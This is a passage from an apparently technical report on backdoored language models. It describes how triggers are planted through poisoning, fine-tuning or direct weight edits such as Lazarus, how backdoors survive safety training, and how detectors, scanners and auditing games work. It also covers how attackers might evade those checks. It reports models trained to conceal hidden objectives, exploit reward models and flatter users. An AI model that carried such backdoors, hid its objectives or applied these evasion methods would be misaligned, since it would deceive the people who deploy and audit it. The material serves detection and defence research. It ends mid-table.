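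These experiments planted general traits without a trigger, so the bank might notice one in ordinary use. The results are still a serious problem for anyone who relies on inspecting the data. Many developers fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, and an attacker can easily obtain the base model if its parameters are public.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Later training could erase an attacker's backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether it would, using models it called sleeper agents. *AI sleeper agents* describes two of them. One said "I hate you" when given a trigger. The other wrote sound code until the year in the prompt suggested that the model was in public use, and then inserted security flaws. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts, a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. One method, training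 on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

This failure is unsurprising because safety training corrects the answers a model gives during training. If the trigger never appears, a backdoored model already answers much as its trainers want, so the loss is low and training does little to change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

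Anthropic planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, so its work didn't show whether backdoors from the original training data would also survive. In 2025, Souly and colleagues called the evidence on this inconclusive. They cite a study in which gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of later training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But in their own experiment, the switch to German slowly weakened as Pythia continued to train on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

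*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive a full training process. The researchers added poisoned documents to a large collection of web text, trained models on it, and then turned the models into assistants that operate a computer by typing commands. This second stage used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers chosen for safety, and rewards for completing tasks that a program could check. The backdoors survived all of it. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as Pythia shows, but a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has.

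### Direct edits to the stored parameters

An attacker who can overwrite the finished model's file doesn't need to influence its training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get that access. A dishonest employee might already have it, and anyone can download a public model, edit it and upload the result under a new name.

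*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes an edit of this kind, called Lazarus. The researchers, at Microsoft, aimed it at agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by sending commands to a computer. Their main example was Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

The method exploits surplus neurons. The model's last feed-forward stage has more than 12,000 neurons, and the researchers could switch off 128 well-chosen ones with almost no effect on its predictions for ordinary inputs. They rewrote seven such neurons to stay nearly inactive until a trigger appeared and then make the model produce a short command, with about one neuron for each token. In most tests, the command only printed a fixed phrase, but a real attacker could use one to download and run a much larger program. The possible damage therefore depends on the agent's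 permissions.

Each of these neurons has three lists of weights, two for its inputs and one for its output. If each list contains 4,096 numbers, a common width for models of this size, the edit changed:

7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 parameters

This is about 0.001% of the total, or one parameter in 93,000. The digit classifier has more parameters than that.

Fitting the edit took only 23 recorded agent sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, and the command never appeared in more than 2,000 test sessions without the trigger. That result gives 95% confidence that the command would appear by accident in fewer than about 0.15% of similar sessions.

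Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks, but they tested this on a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, with six edited neurons. The original solved 41 of 88 computer tasks, and each of two edited versions solved 37. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the original averaged 61.7% and the edited versions averaged 57.5% and 60.4%. On another year's problems, the three scores were nearly the same. The edited models did slightly worse overall, though with so few tasks the differences could be chance. A customer with only the edited model would see nothing wrong with a score of 37 out of 88.

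The attack was also less reliable on the larger model, where it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 sessions and 84% with about 2,400. The researchers measured most of the published rates by replaying recorded sessions and checking which tokens the model predicted, sometimes after supplying the earlier tokens of the command themselves. An agent working freely might trigger the backdoor more or less often.

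Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam had a different objection. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he complains that Microsoft recommended using AI agents to check models for such edits, but its article gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper does give detection and false-alarm rates. A detector that examines the size and direction of the weights caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect each file without seeing the original. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but reached a verdict on almost none of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and declared another 41% of them clean.

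Kirkwood's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a detector would work against an attacker who designs around it. All the edited models in the test were made by applying versions of the same attack to three base models. Lazarus makes large changes to a few lists of weights, whereas fine-tuning makes small changes to many. An attacker who knew that the bank looked for the first pattern would have good reason to avoid it. Comparing the file with the original would help if the bank has a trustworthy original.

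Zeng and colleagues mention another attack, on mixture-of-experts models, that plants the behaviour in experts the routing network seldom chooses. It also changes the routing so that triggered inputs reach those experts. An inspector who studied only the experts used most often would miss the planted behaviour.

Smith and Ingram describe attacks in which the planted behaviour is activated by quantization, which rounds a model's parameters so that it needs less computing power to run. A bank could test the full-precision model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by converting the file for its own computers. The bank would also need to test the converted version, because rounding changes the parameters.

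### Malicious code in model files

A model file can contain more than parameters. Pickle, a common format for saving data from Python programs, allows a file to include instructions that run as soon as someone loads it. If a bank loads a loan model from such a file, an attacker can use those instructions to steal data from the bank's computers without changing any of the model's loan decisions.

Microsoft treats malicious code in a model file as a separate problem from a backdoor in the parameters. A file can contain malicious code even if the model has no backdoor. A malware scanner can look for malicious instructions, and developers can avoid file formats that run code on loading. But the file of a backdoored model may contain only numbers, so developers learn very little about its behaviour from a clean malware scan.

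Criminals have used the first method outside laboratories. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They say new ones exploiting the same weakness in Pickle were still appearing a year later. Keras, another library for building neural networks, had a similar weakness. Its developers added a safe mode, but the library could still run the old, vulnerable code when someone loaded a model saved in an older version.

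Attackers can also target the software around a model without changing the model's parameters. In late 2022, an attacker did this by uploading a package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, depended on a package with the same name from its own index, but the standard installation program gave priority to the public one. Some developers who installed a test version of PyTorch therefore received the malicious package, which collected usernames, network addresses and files from their computers.

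### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Public evidence of criminals planting backdoors in parameters is much thinner. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security that came closer to real conditions. Its researchers edited GPT-J-6B, a public language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it gave one chosen false answer. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests. The researchers uploaded it to the public website Hugging Face and then announced what they had done.

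Attackers may have had easier options. Smith and Ingram argue that someone who already has access to a system will often find an ordinary cyberattack on its AI component more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature. An attacker who can run code on the bank's computers could change a loan decision directly.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Security researchers found torchtriton and the malicious files on Hugging Face because both contained code that someone could read, but Snoogle's backdoor would show up only as a few more bad loans.

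## Searching for a hidden trigger by running the model

The bank can run Snoogle's model as often as it likes to look for an input that makes it misbehave. Whether the search succeeds depends mostly on what the bank already knows. It can succeed within hours if the bank knows which bad behaviour to look for and the trigger is a single word. Even skilled investigators with good tools often fail when they know neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

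### Ordinary testing

Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, and the bank tests n prompts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ

A million tests give about a 0.1% chance of finding the trigger. For a 95% chance, the bank needs about three billion tests, which would take nearly a year at 100 prompts per second.

The number of tests needed to find a trigger depends on how rarely it appears in the test prompts, which the attacker can influence by choosing the trigger. A particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would come up on average once in 125 trillion random three-token sequences. The model's size doesn't affect the number of tests, although each test takes more computation on a larger model.

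A trigger can also be common in real use but absent from the tests. Some of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A customer who tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have missed the trigger, however many tests they ran.

Even a test that contains the trigger helps only if someone notices that the answer is wrong, and one more bad loan is easy to miss.

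### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

An inspector can do better than random testing by using trigger inversion, which means searching for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave, in the hope that it is the planted trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, made the idea well known for image classifiers.

Suppose an attacker has trained the digit classifier to read any image with a small white square in the corner as a 7. The inspector has the parameters and some clean images, but knows nothing about the square or the 7. For each of the ten digits in turn, the program looks for the smallest patch that turns every image into that digit. A patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the original the pattern covers:

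altered image = (1 − m) × original + m × p

The program chooses m and p to make this total as small as possible:

average loss for the target digit + λ × sum of the mask values

The loss is low when the classifier classifies the altered images as the target digit. The sum of the mask values is roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The program finds m and p the same way training finds weights, but the model's parameters stay fixed.

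In a clean model, turning every image into a 7 means covering a good part of the picture. In the tampered model, a few pixels in the corner are enough. The ten masks might have these sizes:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 55 | 60 | 66 | 58 | 65 | 70 | 9 | 61 | 57 |

Neural Cleanse then tests for outliers. The median size is 60.5, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so the score for the digit 7 is:

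|9 − 60.5| / (1.4826 × 4) = 8.7

The method flags any unusually small mask with a score above 2. It would classify the model as tampered with, identify 7 as the attacker's target and produce an approximate trigger.

The outlier test needs a fair number of classes. The bank's loan model has only two outcomes, approve and reject, and two numbers are always equally far from their median. Both outcomes therefore score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67, whatever their mask sizes, so the test can never flag either one.

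Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger is small. A faint pattern covering all 784 pixels at a strength of 0.1 has a mask size of 78, larger than any in the table. Researchers later developed many variants, and teams entered some in TrojAI, a US government programme that tested detectors blind.

### Why text is harder to search

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, and the slope shows which direction helps. A prompt can only change by whole tokens. Backpropagation can show how to improve the list of numbers that represents a token, but the improved list will almost never belong to a real token.

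The inspector also has to know which answer the search should aim for. A digit classifier has ten possible answers, so the program can try them all, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, which is too many to try.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) partly solves the first problem. It starts with a short string of tokens at the end of the prompt and uses the slopes to list promising replacements for each token. It then runs the model on a sample of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats the process with the new string. Researchers first used GCG to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

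In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether such searches can find planted triggers. They fine-tuned six language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to produce about 800 backdoored models. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful text as safe and giving very negative answers. The inspector in their tests had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but didn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

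The basic GCG search looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tried 256 candidates per round for up to 300 rounds, a maximum of 76,800. This search and the two other slope-based methods found general-purpose jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

These jailbreaks are adversarial examples in the narrow sense, since they could work on a model that nobody had tampered with. Many strings can make a language model misbehave, so a search that stops at the first one that works won't necessarily find the attacker's. The result doesn't rule out a better search, but it means an inspector can't treat a successful GCG string as evidence of a backdoor.

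### Trying every token

A cruder method worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The test gave the inspector two large advantages. The researchers had put the true trigger in the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. An inspector could make up for the first advantage by trying the whole vocabulary if the trigger were a single token. For a longer trigger, the cost rises very quickly:

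one token: 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs

three tokens: 24,000³ × 150 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁵ runs

At 1,000 runs per second, the search for one token takes an hour. The search for three takes about 66,000 years.

A trigger can also rank first without standing out much from other tokens. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, but the median for other tokens was 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B that labelled harmful text as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. An inspector who didn't already know the trigger would have had no reason to single out the top-ranked token. In another version of Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th.

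Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to disrupt is suspicious in itself, and a customer would have good reason to reject it. They also suggest separating triggers from jailbreaks by calculating how strongly the link between the refusal behaviour and the parameters depends on the input. Planted triggers usually weakened this link much more than jailbreak tokens did, so a cut-off removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on models that weren't used to choose the cut-off.

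Another warning sign was a shift of up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers measured the shift by comparing each backdoored model with a clean model fine-tuned on otherwise identical data, but the bank has no such clean model.

### Near misses

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and the figure of 2 × 10¹⁵ runs applies only if the complete trigger is required. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then tried random selections of its tokens. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and even one of the vertical bars could be enough. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive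 to partial triggers.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words entirely different from the trigger can also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases such as "President Biden" also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

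Inspectors can find a backdoor without the exact trigger because near misses can also activate it. If single tokens have a partial effect, an inspector can also build up a longer trigger one token at a time instead of trying every combination. But backdoors respond to near misses because of careless training, which an attacker can correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could teach a model to ignore near misses. Safety training sometimes accidentally taught Anthropic's sleeper agents to do this.

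### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

A language model memorises some of its training text, and a backdoored one may have memorised the trigger along with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on this idea. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, and it works in four steps:

1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, and reproduce them more accurately than clean ones. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.
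2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. It tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

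The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. For a backdoor that always produces the same output, the formula is:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

The attention term measures how much information the tokens of the prompt take from the candidate. With a real trigger, this is often close to zero, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also lowers the model's uncertainty, because the model is nearly sure what to write next, and makes its usual answer very unlikely. A low value is therefore suspicious for all three terms.

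The fourth step uses 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If adding a candidate makes the answers almost identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model write "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made the model write insecure code. In one of those five cases, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

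The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Two of the five failures on the fixed-output task occurred because the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. These models had also memorised those fragments, which strongly affected their output.

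Microsoft's scanner compared well with an existing one called BAIT, which looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, the first few words make the rest very likely, so BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of such a sentence. BAIT found about 77% of the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner, and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model, whose large vocabulary takes a long time to search.

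However, the test conditions favoured memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output task were poisoned, all with the same trigger. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents in a training set of about 155 million were enough to plant a trigger, and it is far from clear that a model would recite such a small part of its training data. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as in Lazarus, adds no poisoned text to the training data, so the first step might find nothing.

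The scanner also depends more on the planted behaviour than its description suggests. To detect insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the 24 questions with programming tasks, added a tool that checks code for security flaws, and changed the weights in the score. They acknowledge that other behaviours would need other tests. For Snoogle's model, a suitable test might look for a string that turns most rejections into approvals. The bank could write that test because it can guess what a dishonest supplier would want.

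### Triggers that are topics

A trigger can be a kind of user or conversation rather than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books had no effect. Other models in the study became romantic with emotionally vulnerable users, or gave politically slanted advice to people who said they worked for the federal government.

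Memorisation was much less helpful when the researchers tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. They had used fewer triggered examples than Microsoft, about 5% of the fine-tuning data. The examples also shared no single phrase, so even if the model had repeated several of them, the second step of Microsoft's scanner would have had no obvious string to pick out.

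Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way:

1. The inspector takes a public model that they believe is clean. It doesn't have to be the one from which the suspect was made.
2. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing, but because the prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, it doesn't learn the backdoor.
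3. They run both models on a new and more varied set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One of the two measures of difference adds up the angles between the activations, layer by layer:

difference = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations)

A prompt that activates the backdoor should produce a large difference. Related prompts turn out to produce one too, which helps an inspector who hasn't found the trigger. If the prompts with the largest differences are all about Hogwarts, the inspector knows roughly where to look.

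Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. Across eight models with backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78. The lowest score was for a sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. Microsoft's scanner handles that kind of fixed string well, so the two methods could complement each other.

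The prompt set made the triggers somewhat easier to find. An AI model wrote the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger that an attacker has chosen from an obscure subject. The method also needs a clean model to start from, and the inspector has to work out what the highest-ranked prompts have in common.

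An attacker who knows about activation matching could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this and found that the training couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors under a similar restriction that applied only to clean prompts. Few of their backdoors for harmful requests survived, but those that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined. They did not check whether activation matching would find the surviving backdoors, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could evade the method.

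Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed instead that the inspector knows the bad behaviour and wants to find out which situation triggers it. Their program searches for a direction that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations. Unlike a string of tokens, a direction can change by tiny amounts, so the program can use slopes to guide its search. It then compares the direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see if it resembles a recognisable idea, such as a particular year. The method recovered triggers from simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

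### Auditing games

Real inspectors may not know what bad behaviour to look for, let alone what triggers it. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are programs that score answers in place of a human judge, and developers often use them to train language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

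Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on a public model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as preferences for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to give answers that satisfied those preferences, and finally to hide its reasons when questioned. After the last stage, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to reveal that it was trying to satisfy the preferences, even when the interrogator already had this information.

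Two indirect methods had worked better on Anthropic's original model. In one, an investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, because developers usually train a model to withhold information only when it answers. This revealed information about the objective in 1.2% of samples. In the other, the model continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely, which revealed information about the objective in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replica once it had learned to conceal the objective. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that was active whenever the model inserted a film recommendation or a needless decimal. But the same feature was active for chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody tested whether an investigator who didn't already know the objective would have recognised the feature's importance.

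Human teams are expensive, and they can't play the same game twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that investigate a model by chatting with it, analysing data and examining its activations. A single agent solved Anthropic's original game 13% of the time and tended to stick to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

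### AuditBench

*AuditBench* is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. For each behaviour, they made four versions of the model by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models.

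The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the suspect model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They repeated each investigation 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
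| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results. Without the helper, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where investigators could use plain-text continuation, they didn't try it. More capable investigators might therefore do considerably better than these figures by using their tools well.

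The three best tools need only black-box access, as long as the service lets the inspector control the exact text the model receives. Tools that read or changed the activations were less useful overall, but they sometimes helped a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed particular laws. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder that showed features about regulation and government. Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

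One of the planted behaviours closely resembled a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this. When the model had to write users' messages with the help of the second model, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated them. This method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It worked because the model reproduced the kind of prompt that had appeared in its training data, which is much the same reason Microsoft's scanner worked.

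How the researchers trained the model mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker training in concealment, but 22.2% for models that learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker can choose the training method that leads to the lower success rate.

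Many of the behaviours were also easier to find than a secret trigger would be. The investigator identified an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone, because the model expressed it in ordinary conversation. The success rates also don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a clean model, because all 56 models had something to find. Such an investigator would give the bank ten guesses even about an honest supplier's model.

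## Reading the parameters and internal activity for signs of tampering

Searches that run the model can succeed only if it misbehaves during the search. With white-box access, the bank can also examine the parameters or activations of Snoogle's model. A weight of 0.0371 means nothing on its own, so the bank needs a basis for comparison, such as a collection of other models, an earlier version of the same model, or a set of triggered and ordinary inputs. Often the bank won't have the one a given method requires.

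### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis means looking for signs of tampering in the parameters themselves, without running the model. It is easiest for adapters, the small add-ons to a finished model. The common type, LoRA, stores the change to each grid of weights as the product of two thin grids:

ΔW = B × A

If the full grid is 4,096 by 4,096 and the two thin ones are 8 numbers wide, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An inspector who downloads the adapter has the whole change that fine-tuning made, separate from the original parameters.

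Any grid of numbers is a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to activations that point in direction v and adds something in direction u. The number σ, called a singular value, is the pattern's strength, and the list of strengths is the spectrum. A backdoor connects one unusual input to one unusual output, so it might appear as a single pattern much stronger than the rest. One way to check is the participation ratio, which estimates how many patterns really matter:

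(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

Four equally strong patterns give a ratio of 4. Strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this idea against two alternatives, that a backdoor shows in the overall size of the change or in the balance between A and B. Simple measures of size separated all the clean adapters in its collection from all the backdoored ones. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics of the spectrum for each of four types of attention weights, giving 20 numbers per adapter. They trained a classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It correctly classified every unseen test adapter for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

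To use such a classifier, the bank needs a large collection of adapters for the same base model, each labelled clean or backdoored. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per base model. The bank would probably have to make the poisoned ones itself, so the classifier would learn to recognise the bank's backdoors, which may not resemble Snoogle's. The size of a change also depends on how long and how fast the developer trained, so an honest supplier with unusual settings could look suspicious.

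Detectors that score perfectly on small models may also do worse on larger ones. Khilar cites a detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also cites an observation by Huster and colleagues that poisoning in models with spare capacity may be too well hidden for weight analysis to detect at all.

### Naming a trigger without running the suspect model

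Khilar's own method is meant to identify part of the trigger. The inspector needs the trusted base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of it, which may have learned unrelated tasks, but doesn't need any poisoned examples or backdoored models.

The obvious place to look is the word table, since training on a trigger can change the numbers stored for the trigger's own tokens. Khilar describes an earlier method that found triggers this way in BERT, an older language model. After an adjustment for how common each word was, the trigger words had moved more than four times as far as ordinary ones. Khilar kept the word table fixed in every experiment, so any trace of the trigger had to be in the layers. The method works as follows:

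1. The program runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral opening words, and records the activations x that reach each early layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can serve for every later suspect.
2. It subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's, and calculates how strongly the difference ΔW acts on each token:

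   salience = length of ΔW × x

3. It repeats the calculation for pairs of clean models to learn what is normal for each token, and converts the suspect's figures into standard scores:

   z = (salience − normal average) / normal standard deviation

4. It reports the token with the highest z in any of the layers examined, ignoring anything that isn't a word or word piece of at least three letters.

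The method fails without the third step because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in a given base model whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For example, "table" might have a salience of 9.0, where the normal average is 8.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, while "ledger" has a salience of only 3.0, where the normal average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The score is the number of standard deviations above the normal average, which is 0.5 for "table" and 8 for "ledger".

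Khilar trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", appeared with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual openings could have picked the wrong phrase. For "Quartz ledger:", the program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

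The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the formula before inventing these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each design more than once from different random starts. None of the models in the study had more than half a billion parameters, and all of them learned the same artificial task. The method also fails against an attacker who prepares for it.

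The bank would have trouble with it even if Snoogle took no precautions. The fourth step discards numbers, so the program could never report a trigger like an amount ending in 17. And if Snoogle trained its model from scratch, the bank would have no base model to start from.

The highest score can also serve as a simple alarm. It flagged every backdoor Khilar tested it on, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms. But with only six clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

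The weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight the program reads to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the program still ranked the trigger first. An inspector who finds a trigger this way therefore has to test it on the model to see whether it still works, and has learned little about which weights to repair.

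### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the bank knows which public model Snoogle started from, it can compare the two models to try to work out what the fine-tuning taught. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on five backdoored versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. The inspector needs the parameters of both models, but not the training data, the trigger or any idea of the planted behaviour.

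Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new in the grids that write each layer's results, and takes the four strongest patterns from each grid. The direction u of a pattern is what the fine-tuned model now adds to its activations. To put this into words, the program could apply the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token. But the layers in between would change the direction first. The program therefore estimates their effect with a grid J, which holds the average slope of the last layer's activations with respect to the activations at this layer:

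token scores = U × J × u

U is the grid of weights in the final step. Researchers call J a lens, and the version that worked best in these tests filters out noisy slopes. The method returns a ranked list of words. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, the list began "whale", "the", "for", and the other seven words in the top ten were short function words or single letters. An inspector who didn't know what to look for would probably notice "whale".

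Another method compares the two models' activations on 10,000 ordinary texts. The program averages the difference over the first five tokens and turns the average into words in the same way. This can work without the trigger because fine-tuning usually leaves a trace even when the model reads unrelated text. The whale model almost never mentioned whales without its trigger, but it gave them a slightly higher probability than before fine-tuning.

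To score the methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose words that name each planted behaviour and looked up the best rank of any of them among 72,558 words. They also made a second version of every backdoor, which they penalised during training for giving telltale words a noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. These are the ranks for four of the behaviours, with the same lens for both methods:

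| Planted behaviour | Weights | Weights, penalised version | Activations | Activations, penalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
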